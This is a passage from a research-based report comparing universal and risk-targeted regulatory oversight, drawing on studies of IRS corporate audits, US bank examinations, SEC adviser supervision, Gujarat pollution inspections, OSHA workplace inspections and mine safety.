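In the University of Michigan's *Tax time brings out procrastinators and evaders*, Slemrod explains that most of the rich taxpayers already used tax preparers, so the fall in this group was not due to the letters driving them to hire one. Their conversations with the preparers might have changed, though.

*The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, a working paper by Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998), explains its results by treating the audit as a negotiation. A taxpayer who expects to negotiate has a reason to report less than she thinks she owes. If she believes she owes $100,000, for example, she may expect the auditor to open at $120,000 and settle halfway between their two figures, so she should report $80,000 to end up at $100,000. Richer taxpayers are more likely to treat the return as an opening bid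 because they have professional help and because the right answer is more often open to argument.

The high-income taxpayers had made only an opening bid, so they may have ended up paying as much as they would have without the letter. The size of the fall is also uncertain, because these taxpayers were only part of a group of 1,724 and high incomes can vary widely from year to year. Ayers and colleagues think the same logic probably applies to large companies, which also have professional help. But companies also report their income to shareholders, which may give them different preferences about avoiding tax.

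### Where the prospect of an audit worked

Kleven and colleagues (2011) ran a larger experiment in Denmark, with more than 40,000 taxpayers. In the first year, the Danish tax agency thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters to randomly chosen employees in both halves, telling some that it would certainly audit them and others that they had a 50 percent chance of an audit. The letters increased the income that people reported themselves, and the certain threat had a stronger effect than the 50 percent threat. The letters had no effect on income that employers, banks and other third parties had already reported to the agency.

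The first year's audits help explain the difference. Taxpayers had evaded tax on roughly 40 percent of self-reported income but on well under 1 percent of income reported by third parties. When an employer reports a wage directly, the agency can check it against the employee's return by computer. An employee who hides part of the wage is therefore likely to be caught even if the audit rate is tiny, so threatening an audit adds almost no deterrence. The Minnesota results fit this pattern, since the letters had little effect on people with few opportunities to evade.

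Making audits certain also reduced corruption in Indonesia. Olken (2007) studied more than 600 village road projects, in which officials could bill for materials and labour that never went into the road. The usual chance of a government audit was 4 percent. In randomly chosen villages, officials learned before construction began that auditors would definitely examine their project. Engineers later took samples from the finished roads and estimated what each had really cost.

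Missing spending fell by about eight percentage points, from roughly 28 percent of costs to 19 percent. This is a large effect, but about two-thirds of the theft continued even when an audit was certain. Officials in the audited villages also gave more of the road project's jobs to their relatives, a way of benefiting that auditors would find harder to penalise.

The simplest explanation for the difference between the Indonesian officials and the American companies is that they started with different chances of being audited. Raising the audit probability from 4 to 100 percent, as happened to the officials, multiplies the expected penalty by 25. If a large company outside the IRS program already had a 50 percent chance of an audit, entering the program would only double its expected penalty.

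The auditors also had different evidence. An engineer can dig up a road and measure the gravel, but a tax auditor may have no outside record of the right price for a patent that one subsidiary sells to another. *Tax Administration* (1994), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed the IRS program when it covered the 1,700 largest corporations. It concluded that no one could determine the proper amount of tax these companies owed, because of the complexity and ambiguity involved. Even when a firm is certain to be audited, the audit cannot reliably detect a violation if no one can determine what the firm should have done to comply.

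The consequences also differed. The Indonesian auditors were to present their findings at an open village meeting, so an official risked public disgrace as well as prosecution. A company that loses a dispute over an arguable tax position may owe little more than the original tax and interest, and can often negotiate the amount down. These explanations are plausible, but none of the studies varied the evidence, the consequences and the room for negotiation separately, so it is hard to know how much each contributed.

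### After the audit

Universal audits recur, so their effects also depend on what people learn from the previous one. In the basic Allingham and Sandmo model, taxpayers learn nothing from an audit because they already know the audit probability and the penalty. Real taxpayers may raise or lower their estimate of the risk after an audit. In some laboratory experiments, people cheat more right after an audit, apparently because they think another is unlikely to follow so soon. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who believed that two shells would not land in the same place.

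In *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) studied about 380,000 self-employed Americans. The IRS had audited more than 3,000 of them face to face and almost 14,000 by post for the 2014 tax year. It had picked most of these taxpayers because their returns looked risky, so the researchers reweighted the unaudited taxpayers to resemble the audited ones on more than 200 variables, including the agency's risk scores. They then compared how each group's reported tax changed over time.

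| Type of audit | Audit began before the next return | Audit began after the next return |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | Reported tax up 42% ($2,500) on average over two years | Up about 21% ($1,600) |
| By post | Down 3% in the first year and 6% in the second | Up 26% ($1,294) in the first year after the audit |

The results for earlier tax years were similar. Beer and colleagues could not explain why early postal audits reduced reported tax and later ones did not. The type of issue audited did not explain the difference, and they suspect psychological factors did.

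People often do not take postal audits seriously. In a survey of people known to have been audited, most of those audited by post said the IRS had not audited them. Yet about 85 percent of individual audits in 2023 were postal, in large part because they are cheap. A face-to-face audit costs the IRS $6,418 on average and a postal one $564, according to figures from Boning and colleagues (2024) cited by Beer and colleagues. A government that tried to audit everyone on a fixed budget would be under pressure to use postal audits, which affect later conduct less reliably.

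People may change what they report after a postal audit without complying any better. Guyton, Leibel and colleagues (2018) found in *Tax Enforcement and Tax Policy* that people who had claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers, became less likely to claim it after a postal audit. Some may have stopped making false claims, but others may have given up a benefit they were entitled to.

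Studies of random audits generally find stronger and more consistent effects. Boning and colleagues estimated that audited Americans later paid additional tax worth at least three times the revenue from the audit itself. In Britain, Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023) found that reported tax stayed higher for five years after an audit, and that only people with errors on their returns responded. If companies respond the same way, auditing every firm in a mostly compliant class would change the conduct of relatively few of them.

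These estimates probably overstate what an annual audit would add. An unexpected audit can persuade a taxpayer that audits are more likely than she thought, but a company that already expects one every year has no reason to raise its estimate. Beer and colleagues also note that earlier research found worse compliance after audits that failed to detect violations.

Evidence on companies is harder to reconcile with the IRS program. Choi and Kim used generative AI to identify tax audits from US companies' public disclosures. They found that audits deterred tax avoidance but also reduced investment and employment. According to Bayes Business School's *Tax audits cast a lingering chill over targeted firms, study suggests*, compliance peaked during the audit and remained higher afterwards. Choi thinks auditors examining old returns also watch current ones, because they can see confidential information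 about the company's contracts.

If so, a permanent audit should have kept companies at that peak, but Ayers and colleagues found no increase in tax payments when companies entered the program. But their comparison companies were often under audit too, and moving from occasional to permanent audits may raise tax payments much less than starting audits where there were none.

### The effect on people who are not audited

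Most taxpayers are never audited, so even a small change in their behavior can raise more tax than the audits recover. Plumley and colleagues estimated this effect, known as general deterrence, over a period when the IRS cut its audit rate for individuals from 1 percent in 2008 to 0.5 percent in 2014. They measured evasion using the agency's random audits and related it to audit rates from earlier years, since taxpayers take time to notice a change. On average, each dollar the IRS spent on audits raised about $3 directly and another $5 to $20 from taxpayers who responded to the prospect of an audit.

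Earlier estimates put the indirect revenue from audits at between 2 and 11 times the direct revenue. The range is wide because it is hard to separate the effect of the audit rate from everything else that affects tax reporting. Studies that compared postcode areas found mixed evidence of any effect. The case for some general deterrence is stronger than these estimates alone suggest, because researchers have also traced how it spreads between taxpayers. Plumley and colleagues cite findings that people become more compliant after the IRS audits or visits another client of their tax preparer, and that a company's suppliers report more accurately after the company is audited.

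This evidence supports doing more audits when the rate is around 1 percent, but it offers less support for raising the rate to 100 percent. The estimated returns were larger in the later years, when audits had become scarcer, which suggests that each extra audit deters less as audits become more common. Much of the benefit comes from people the IRS does not audit. A universal audit leaves no unaudited firms in the regulated class, though suppliers and competitors outside it might still respond.

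### The IRS moves to selective audits

In May 2019 the IRS replaced the annual audits with the Large Corporate Compliance program. The new program still uses a points system to define the class, but a computer now does the scoring that local staff used to do by hand. The IRS argued in *LB&I Announces Large Corporate Compliance Program* (2019) that automation made membership more objective. The program then uses data analysis to find the returns in the class with the highest risk of non-compliance. The IRS describes this in *Large Corporate Compliance program (LCC)* as a move away from continuous audits and towards risk-based ones.

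The new system leaves some discretion to auditors. According to the IRS's *4.50.3 Large Corporate Compliance Program* (2024), a company now needs 15 points to qualify, and an algorithm sorts the qualifying returns into categories. The audit team receives a recommended course of action for each return. If the team wants to depart from it, such as by closing the case without an examination, it must explain why and get a senior director's approval.

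Despite the change, one of the new program's stated goals is to increase audits of the largest corporate taxpayers, because audit rates there "have been too low". The IRS's *4.50.2 Other Workload Selection and Research* (2026) gives limited resources as a reason for selecting. TIGTA's *The Large Case Examination Selection Method Consistently Results in High No-Change Rates* (2020), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, criticised the agency's record of selecting cases.

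The switch created a natural test of what happens when audits stop being certain. Companies that had expected an audit every year now had some chance of escaping one, and could improve that chance by making their returns look less risky. If certainty had been holding down tax avoidance, these companies' tax payments should have fallen relative to those of similar companies that were never in the old program. If Mills and Sansing were right, payments might even have risen. No published study appears to have made this comparison, and the IRS does not seem to have released its own evaluation.

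## Examining every bank and investment adviser

Federal law requires regulators to conduct a full, on-site examination of every insured US bank, large or small, at least once every 12 to 18 months. IRS managers could leave a company out of their annual audit program, but bank regulators cannot exempt a bank. The main justification is deposit insurance. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays most depositors when a bank fails, so they have little reason to check whether their own bank is sound, and the FDIC could lose money on any bank it insures.

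Investment advisers manage clients' money without that guarantee. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the larger ones, examines only a fraction of them each year.

### From loan files to enforcement orders

Banks normally have a full examination every 12 months, but some smaller banks qualify for an 18-month interval, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). To qualify, a small bank supervised by the Federal Reserve must also be well capitalised, hold one of the top two ratings for its management and its overall condition, and have no formal enforcement order outstanding, according to Sheppard's *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion* (2026). The exception resembles the lightly inspected group in Harrington's model, since a bank with a good record is examined less often but can return to the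 shorter interval if its record worsens.

Examiners also monitor banks between visits. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says in *Examinations* (2025) that its examiners analyse each community bank's main financial indicators every quarter and discuss changes with its managers. On site, examiners concentrate on the competence of management, compliance with banking rules and the quality of the bank's assets, especially its loans, according to STL.News' *Fed Eases Examination Rules for Community Banks* (2026). Visits are most useful for checking loans. A bank's accounts may show a loan at its full value of $5 million although the borrower is close to insolvency, and an outsider can't tell without reading the loan file.

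The examiners then rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, whose initials give the CAMELS system its name. They also give the bank an overall rating on the same scale. Regulators keep the ratings confidential, so a poor one does not bring the public disgrace that Indonesian officials risked at their village meetings.

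A weakness can lead to several responses. The OCC and the FDIC set out the steps in a rule that they finished in August 2026, as National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision* (2026) describes:

- A supervisory observation points out a weakness but does not oblige the bank to do anything.
- A Matter Requiring Attention (MRA) obliges the bank to fix an imprudent practice that "could reasonably be expected" to do it material financial harm, or an actual violation of banking law.
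- An enforcement action for an "unsafe or unsound practice" requires material harm that has already happened or is likely if the practice continues, or a material risk of loss to the insurance fund.

Suppose a bank has lent heavily against office buildings. Untidy reports on those loans might merit an observation. If the bank has no plan for a foreseeable fall in rents that could badly damage it, examiners could issue a matter requiring attention (MRA). If large losses are already likely, the agency could escalate to a formal order. The agencies set no numerical thresholds for "likely" or "material", so two examiners might respond differently to the same bank. The law fixes how often examiners visit, but they decide how many loan files to open and how hard to press the bank about what they find.

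### What more examination does

Comparing heavily supervised banks with lightly supervised ones is misleading, because supervisors spend more time at banks that are already in trouble. Rezende and Wu (2013), in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, suggest that this may be why earlier research found little evidence that supervision helps. The uncertainty matters because supervision is expensive. In later slides, Rezende and Wu put the resources of US federal bank supervision at more than 10,000 people and $2 billion.

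In their own study, Rezende and Wu use the size limit for the longer examination cycle. A bank just above the limit needs an examination every 12 months, while a similar bank just below it may be able to wait 18. Some banks below the limit are still examined yearly because their ratings are poor, so the average difference in the time between examinations is less than six months, and the estimate has to account for this. Congress has also moved the limit several times. If banks of a certain size performed better for some unrelated reason, they should also have done so when the limit was different, so Rezende and Wu use those years to remove such differences.

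Sun (2014), discussing the study, says that more frequent examinations raised banks' return on equity by reducing their loan losses. Sun finds this odd, because a bank that could become both safer and more profitable should not have needed an examiner to make it do so. One possible explanation is that managers of small banks overlook bad loans until somebody else reads the files, in which case examinations correct mistakes as well as deterring misconduct. Emmons (2012), also discussing the study, warns that it covers small US banks and gives no general evidence about large ones.

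*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) examines larger banks. The Federal Reserve supervises banks through 12 regional districts and gives the biggest banks in each district extra attention. A bank that ranks among the top five in one district might rank much lower in another. In early results on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2016), the top five received 15 to 50 percent more supervisory hours than banks of similar size outside the top five.

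Hirtle and colleagues matched top-ranked banks with similar banks of lower rank. The top-ranked banks had less risky loans, were less volatile and suffered less in industry downturns, yet did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. This is some of the better evidence that extra supervision need not reduce a firm's growth or profits, although matching cannot rule out that being a leading local bank makes managers more cautious for reasons other than supervision.

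In the 1980s, officials ordered the office that supervised savings and loans, or thrifts, in several southern states to move from Little Rock to Dallas. Thirty-seven of the 48 employees in its supervision department left rather than move, and the two remaining field agents had to watch almost 500 thrifts, according to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*. In 1986 officials in Washington sent in 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks.

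Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, compared these thrifts with thrifts in other districts that faced the same regulations. The thrifts that had lost their examiners made riskier loans, grew faster, relied more on low-quality capital and became more likely to fail. Their failures also cost more, partly because the depleted office took longer to close insolvent thrifts. In a 2017 draft, Kandrac and Schlusche report that the additional risk-taking stopped once the outside examiners arrived.

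That last finding is somewhat uncertain because oil prices also collapsed in 1986, which would have discouraged lending in Texas with or without examiners. The earlier rise in risk is harder to attribute to other causes, since the rules had not changed and still covered every thrift, but hardly anyone was checking.

*The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2019) gives more direct evidence of what examiners find. Italian supervisors inspect some banks without warning, and the researchers treat the choice of banks as close to random. Inspected banks became more likely to reclassify loans as non-performing, meaning the borrower was no longer repaying as agreed. The researchers infer that banks otherwise hide losses by continuing to lend to failing companies, which can then appear to keep up their payments.

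Lending fell temporarily after the inspections. The banks then changed their lending policies, and Passalacqua and colleagues conclude that the wider economy benefited. The borrowers were presumably just as weak before the inspections, so a regulator relying on the banks' own reports would have underestimated the losses.

Giving one bank more supervision can also leave less for another. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021) modelled how the Federal Reserve divides its supervisors' working hours. They estimate that average risk across all banks rose when it moved staff towards the largest banks after 2008. The Federal Reserve may still have been right to move them, because the failure of a very large bank does far more damage than the failure of a small one. But the smaller banks became riskier even though they stayed in the examination cycle.

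### Investment advisers under a lighter regime

The SEC has never examined advisers nearly as often as regulators examine banks. In a January 2011 study for Congress, its staff reported that the share of registered advisers examined each year had fallen from 18 percent in 2004 to 9 percent in 2010. At the 2010 rate, the average adviser would be examined about once every 11 years. The share has since risen to roughly 15 percent, and the SEC uses risk signals to choose many of the advisers it examines.

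The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US law passed in response to the 2008 financial crisis, moved advisers with between $25 million and $100 million of client assets from the SEC to state regulators. *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar, 2019) compared client complaint rates for these advisers and for those who stayed with the SEC, before and after the move. The chance of a complaint against a transferred adviser rose by 30 to 40 percent of its usual level. More of the complaints alleged that an adviser had breached the duty to put the client's interests first.

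Complaints are an imperfect measure of misconduct. Reuter (2018), discussing the study, notes that a change of regulator can alter the chance of detecting misconduct as well as the amount of it. For example, if state officials were more responsive to local investors, those investors might complain more about the same conduct. In an early summary, *Who Should Regulate Financial Advisors?*, the researchers reply that the effect was strongest among advisers based far from their state regulator. Charoenwong and colleagues also found larger increases in complaints in states whose regulators had fewer resources. Clients there had less reason to expect help from the state, so worse conduct is the more likely explanation.

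The advisers whose conduct worsened most tended to have past complaints against them, more conflicts of interest and less competition. A regulator can look up all three before deciding whom to visit, so one with too few staff to examine every adviser could have used them to choose those most likely to take advantage of weak oversight.

### More supervision, or supervision of every firm

These studies provide good evidence that supervision changes what financial firms do, but much less evidence about whether it has to reach every firm. In the studies by Rezende and Wu and by Hirtle and colleagues, examiners visited both groups of banks, and one group received more visits or more hours. The results support spending more on supervision, and are compatible with spending the extra money on selected banks.

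The Italian study compares inspected banks with uninspected ones, so it measures specific deterrence, the effect of an inspection on the bank inspected, but not the effect of knowing that an inspection might come. Surprise inspections of some banks evidently exposed a good deal of bad lending, even though no rule required every bank to be inspected at a fixed interval.

The thrifts come closest to a test of coverage because supervision collapsed for a whole class at once, but they only show the difference between ordinary supervision and almost none. If the Dallas office had kept enough examiners to visit the riskiest half of its thrifts, it might have prevented most of the damage, or the other half might have noticed that they weren't being examined and started to gamble. None of this research compares examining every bank with spending the same number of hours only on suspect ones, which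 would settle the matter.

The argument for examining every bank therefore rests more on how banking works. A bank can hide losses for years, its condition can change quickly, and the public pays for some of its mistakes. Each of these facts makes it risky to skip a bank because its last report looked good, but they don't determine how often examiners should visit.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023, a day after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Supervisors examined the bank regularly and had been writing to it about its weaknesses for more than a year.

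In April 2023 the Federal Reserve published its own account, *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank*. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for comparable banks. Supervisors had found serious weaknesses in its planning for withdrawals in 2021, and in 2022 they lowered their rating of its management. In their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations they had also noticed problems with how it handled interest-rate risk, but they did not issue a formal finding on it until November 2022. They were still preparing an enforcement agreement when the bank collapsed.

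The review gives several reasons for the delay. The bank's assets had roughly tripled in two years, which moved it into a stricter supervisory group with a new team and a long period to adjust. Decisions depended on consensus, and supervisors kept gathering evidence after they had enough to act. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. Michael Barr, who led the review, had taken over as head of supervision only in July 2022, so he had an interest in criticizing policy under his predecessor, but the dates of the findings do not depend on his interpretation.

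More frequent examinations would probably have made little difference. The audit probability in the compliance condition was already 1, and examiners had detected many of the problems, but the bank faced no serious penalty for leaving them unsolved. Another letter about the same weakness is unlikely to work when earlier ones have failed. Examining interest-rate risk earlier and more thoroughly might have helped, if somebody had then forced the bank to reduce it.

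Staffing may have contributed too. According to the review, the banking sector's assets grew by 37 percent between 2016 and 2022, while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3 percent. A duty to examine every bank does not ensure that staffing keeps up with the sector's growth.

Critics have long complained that bank supervisors act too slowly. *Supervising failing banks* (2026) cites work going back to 1990 on how leniency towards failing banks makes crises more expensive. It also cites the opposite complaint, that supervisors restrict credit too much. US regulators have recently given more weight to the burden on banks.

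### Longer intervals and narrower examinations

In October 2025 the OCC announced that it would drop every examination requirement for community banks that came from its own policy rather than from law. The change took effect in January 2026 and applies to banks with up to $30 billion in assets. Examiners previously had to assess every lender's risk of discriminating between borrowers in each examination cycle, for example, and examine active users of financial derivatives every year. They now decide case by case whether to make these checks. The OCC reasoned that most community banks are well run and take little risk, and that needless checks distract them from serving customers.

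The OCC must still conduct a full examination every 12 to 18 months because a statute requires it. But its examiners will rely more on a bank's own reports and internal audits where they judge these reliable. The OCC has also given itself discretion over how often it reviews community banks' lending to poorer neighbourhoods, and has told examiners to narrow their checks of information technology and cybersecurity (OCC, 2026).

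The Federal Reserve moved in the same direction in November 2025. It told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and not give "excessive attention" to procedures and paperwork, according to Simpson Thacher & Bartlett's *Fed Issues New Principles To Significantly Shift Bank Supervisory Priorities* (2025). Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Overhauls Its Approach To Supervision* reports that examiners should also accept an internal audit department's conclusion that a bank has fixed a problem, if the department is satisfactory.

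The case of Silicon Valley Bank supports both sides of the argument over this shift. Its supervisors wrote many findings about governance and procedures but no formal finding about its exposure to interest rates, which is the kind of distraction the Federal Reserve now wants to avoid. But they were also slow to act because they thought they needed more proof. The August 2026 rule, which applies to banks under the OCC and the FDIC, requires examiners to support their findings with objective facts and a link to material harm. This could make future examiners even slower to act.

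In 2026 Congress made more banks eligible for a full examination every 18 months instead of every 12. The longer cycle was open to qualifying banks with less than $1 billion in assets until 2018, when the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC put a $3 billion limit into effect. The 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act doubled the limit to $6 billion, and the agencies applied the change in September. They said in *Agencies Reduce Regulatory Burden for Community Banks* (2026) that it would save time and resources at low-risk institutions and that off-site monitoring would continue between examinations. *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks* (Perera, 2026) reports that nearly 200 banks may benefit. If 200 banks moved to the longer cycle, the agencies would conduct about 67 fewer full examinations a year.

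Rezende and Wu studied almost exactly this difference in frequency, and their results suggest that the banks' loan losses will rise somewhat. The banks in their study were much smaller, though, since the limit was below $1 billion at the time, and a $5 billion bank may have better internal controls. The Italian evidence is a reason to doubt that off-site monitoring can fully replace the visits, because such monitoring depends largely on figures that the banks supply. The longer cycle could still reduce total losses across the system if the agencies send the examiners to weaker banks, but if they cut the examiners' jobs, banks will face less supervision.

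## Inspecting factories, mines and consumer products

An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat came closer than any of the banking studies to comparing inspections across a whole class with inspections aimed at suspects. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, to double the inspection rate at a random half of 960 plants. The board's officials normally choose which plants to visit, but the extra visits were assigned by lottery.

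### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

The board's rules already required it to inspect every plant in the most polluting industries, with routine visits every 90 days to large and medium-sized plants and once a year to small ones. An earlier version of the study, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014), reports that the board had too few staff for this and inspected plants about half as often as the rules prescribed. Officials chose which plants to visit using their own judgment. In the half of the sample without extra visits, 44 percent of plants had fewer than one inspection a year, while a few had nine.

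The experiment ran for about two years from 2009. New inspection teams received a random list of treated plants each morning. Their reports went into the same files as all other inspection reports, and the officials who decided on penalties did not know which visits belonged to the experiment. At the end, independent teams, mainly from university engineering departments, measured the plants' emissions and did not share the results with the regulator.

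| | Plants without extra visits | Plants with extra random visits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections per plant per year | 1.40 | 3.24 |
| Plants found above 5 times a legal limit in the first year | 33 | 35 |
| Plants found above 10 times a legal limit in the first year | 12 | 10 |
| Final pollution readings within the limit | 61% | about 65% |
| Estimated cost to the plant per inspection | $2,650 | $1,340 |

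The extra visits uncovered many more violations. Citations more than doubled, and the board threatened more plants with closure. But it did not close significantly more of them, and treated plants installed no more pollution-control equipment than the others. The rise in compliance could be due to chance (p = 0.087), and average emissions did not fall significantly. Most of the plants that improved had been just over the limit.

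More than doubling the number of inspections uncovered almost no additional extreme polluters, so officials apparently already knew which plants these were. The board reserves its harshest penalties mainly for plants that pollute at more than five times the limit, and 87 percent of cases ended after a single inspection. In terms of the compliance condition, the experiment therefore raised the audit probability for many moderately dirty plants whose expected penalty was close to zero.

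Nobody formally told the plants that inspections would become more frequent. When surveyors asked them to recall their inspections in 2010, the treated plants reported on average only 0.71 more inspections than the others, less than half the true difference. A universal rule that firms knew about and believed might deter more than this experiment did. Gujarat's existing rule was public, but years of missed visits had given plants good reason not to believe it.

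### What the regulator's own choices were worth

The cost estimates in the table measure how much pressure each inspection put on a plant. The records don't show the profits a plant loses when it is closed, so Duflo and colleagues inferred that cost from how much plants would spend on equipment to avoid the risk of closure. An average inspection led to $1,690 of equipment spending and $960 of penalties in the group without extra visits, compared with $710 and $620 in the treated group.

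Multiplying these costs by the number of visits gives about $3,700 a year for each plant without extra visits and $4,300 for each treated plant. The 1.84 extra visits therefore added only about $340 per visit. This figure is rough, and it doesn't directly measure the benefit to the public, since a closure can cost a plant a great deal without making the air much cleaner.

The return may be low because the lottery sent inspectors to the wrong plants, or because a third visit to the same plant achieves less than the first. In the 2018 article, Duflo and colleagues use a model of the regulator's choices to separate these two causes. They estimate that inspections assigned by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

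This comparison holds the number of inspections fixed, but it comes from a simulation. No group of plants in the experiment had its usual inspections replaced by random ones. The model also assumes that officials choose which plants to inspect to reduce pollution as much as possible, though some may have other aims.

There is independent evidence that officials do look for dirty plants. *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) uses the final emissions readings, which the board never saw, to predict where the board sent inspectors the following year. Plants above five times the limit received about 0.67 more inspections than compliant plants, when the average was 1.39. The pattern held after controlling for the board's own recent readings, so officials seem to know things about local plants that their measurements don't capture.

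Regulators still know little about plants' pollution, according to the 2018 article, and better monitoring would reduce emissions. The supplement simulates 900 plants to explore how a regulator's information should affect which ones it inspects. A regulator that can observe little of the variation in pollution does best by sending most of its inspectors to the few plants that look dirtiest. With better information, it should spread its visits more widely, because it can then find moderately dirty plants that would be cheap to clean up. Poor information is therefore not a reason for a regulator with few inspectors to visit every plant equally often.

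Discretion has a bad reputation in India for other reasons. Pande and Ryan (2023) quote a 2011 speech in which the prime minister, Manmohan Singh, called for enforcing environmental standards without bringing back the "License Permit Raj", the old system of extensive business permits. Corruption would also complicate the experiment's results. The estimated penalties include any bribe that a plant pays to have a closure order lifted, but omit bribes that inspectors might demand on every visit. Visiting every plant more often would increase such bribes.

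### Random inspections and workplace injuries

Random inspections did much better in California. Since 1993 the state has required its workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, to inspect some workplaces at random, as well as after accidents and complaints. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 workplaces inspected at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

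The inspections took place between 1996 and 2006 in high-hazard industries, according to Harvard Business School's *New study shows that workplace inspections save lives, don't destroy jobs* (2012). In the four years after an inspection, inspected workplaces had 9.4 percent fewer injury claims and 26 percent lower compensation costs than the comparison group. The average saving was about $355,000. The study used compensation claims rather than workplace injury logs because workplaces often keep better logs after an inspection, which can make injuries appear to rise when only the recording has improved.

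They found no sign that inspections harmed the firms' survival, employment, sales or total payroll. Levine (2012) testified to Congress that inspections had not reduced credit ratings or wages either. With 409 inspected workplaces, the study could have missed a small effect on jobs, but its results make it unlikely that the typical inspection seriously damages a business.

A later study, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), examined a program that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ran from 2001 to 2010. The program gave priority to workplaces with high recent injury rates and chose some of them at random for inspection. The study found that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, again a fall of 9 percent. These workplaces were dangerous, since the figures imply that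 a typical one would otherwise have had about 27 serious injuries in that time.

The researchers then used machine learning to test whether OSHA could have made better choices about which workplaces to inspect. It could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same budget by inspecting the workplaces where a visit was likely to prevent the most. Inspecting those with the highest predicted number of injuries would have worked nearly as well. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024) puts the gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade.

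The two selection rules can pick different workplaces. Suppose a warehouse has 40 injuries a year, mostly from lifting, and an inspection would prevent one of them. A workshop has 15 injuries, five of them caused by unguarded machines. Under a rule based on predicted injuries, the inspector goes to the warehouse, although a visit to the workshop would prevent more. Since both rules did well in the study, such cases may be fairly uncommon. OSHA's larger mistake was relying on old injury records, because a bad year can be partly bad luck and the hazard may be gone by the time an inspector arrives.

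Injury records also depend on what employers report. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that selecting firms by injury rate alone sends OSHA to many fully compliant firms and misses many bad ones. Some of the missed firms report injuries inaccurately, and others expose workers to dangers that have not yet caused serious harm.

The possible gain from better targeting is less certain than the average effect of an inspection. In a conference version of the study, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017) estimated the gain at 66 percent instead of 100, so the estimate depends a good deal on the method. OSHA has also never tried the new targeting rules, and firms that learned how the algorithm worked might change what they report. But OSHA and its state partners inspect fewer than 1 percent of the workplaces they oversee, so they have to choose which ones to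 inspect. The random inspections allowed the researchers to find out which choices would have been better.

### Why a random visit helped in one place and barely in the other

Random inspections cut injuries but hardly affected pollution, probably because owners gain more from preventing injuries than from reducing pollution. An employer who prevents an injury avoids a compensation claim, and may be glad to learn about a hazard that managers had overlooked. A factory owner who cuts smoke pays for the equipment, while the neighbours get most of the benefit. The level of hazard cannot explain the difference, because both experiments covered dangerous industries.

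Violations also differ in how easy they are to see and how much they cost to fix. An inspector can see a missing guard on a saw, and the owner can often fit one within days. In Gujarat, installing pollution-control equipment cost about $17,000 on average, and inspectors often left without collecting the samples that would have revealed a violation. Finally, the Gujarat plants without extra visits already had 1.4 inspections a year on average, while most American workplaces go many years without one. No study has varied these conditions separately, but the differences suggest that visiting every firm works best where faults are visible, owners can fix them cheaply, and inspectors have rarely come before.

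### Four inspections a year in every underground mine

Inspectors must visit every US underground mine four times a year, far more often than they visit ordinary workplaces. Annual deaths in US coal mines fell from 260 in 1970 to fewer than 20 in most recent years. The industry now employs far fewer people and has better equipment, so inspections explain only part of the decline.

Defenders of OSHA often say that its effects look small because it inspects so rarely. Kniesner and Leeth (2004), in *Data Mining Mining Data*, saw underground coal mines as a good test of this excuse because they are inspected regularly. They ran more than 200 versions of their statistical analysis, and even the version most favourable to the mine inspectors showed only a small effect of enforcement on injuries. Since every mine in the study had regular inspections, though, the results measure the effect of more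 or less enforcement and cannot show what would happen if inspections stopped.

Inspectors do not always meet the requirement. In 2007 the Labor Department's inspector general reported that MSHA, the federal mine agency, had missed required inspections at about 15 percent of underground coal mines in fiscal year 2006. The inspector general blamed limited resources and a lack of management emphasis. MSHA still came far closer to its required schedule than the Gujarat board did.

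Frequent inspections also did not prevent the April 2010 explosion at Upper Big Branch, a coal mine in West Virginia, which killed 29 miners. MSHA had issued the mine more than 500 citations and orders in the previous year. Investigators concluded that the operator had let explosive coal dust build up, which turned a small ignition of gas into a large blast. MSHA's internal review found that its inspectors had overlooked serious problems with the dust and the ventilation. A computer error had also kept the mine off a list of repeat violators that might have faced tougher action.

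Inspectors found many violations at Upper Big Branch, but neither the citations nor the fines changed how the company ran the mine. Supervisors failed in much the same way at Silicon Valley Bank. The mine operator's security guards also made violations harder to detect by radioing ahead when inspectors arrived at the gate, which gave crews underground time to correct or hide what they could.

### Preparing for the inspector

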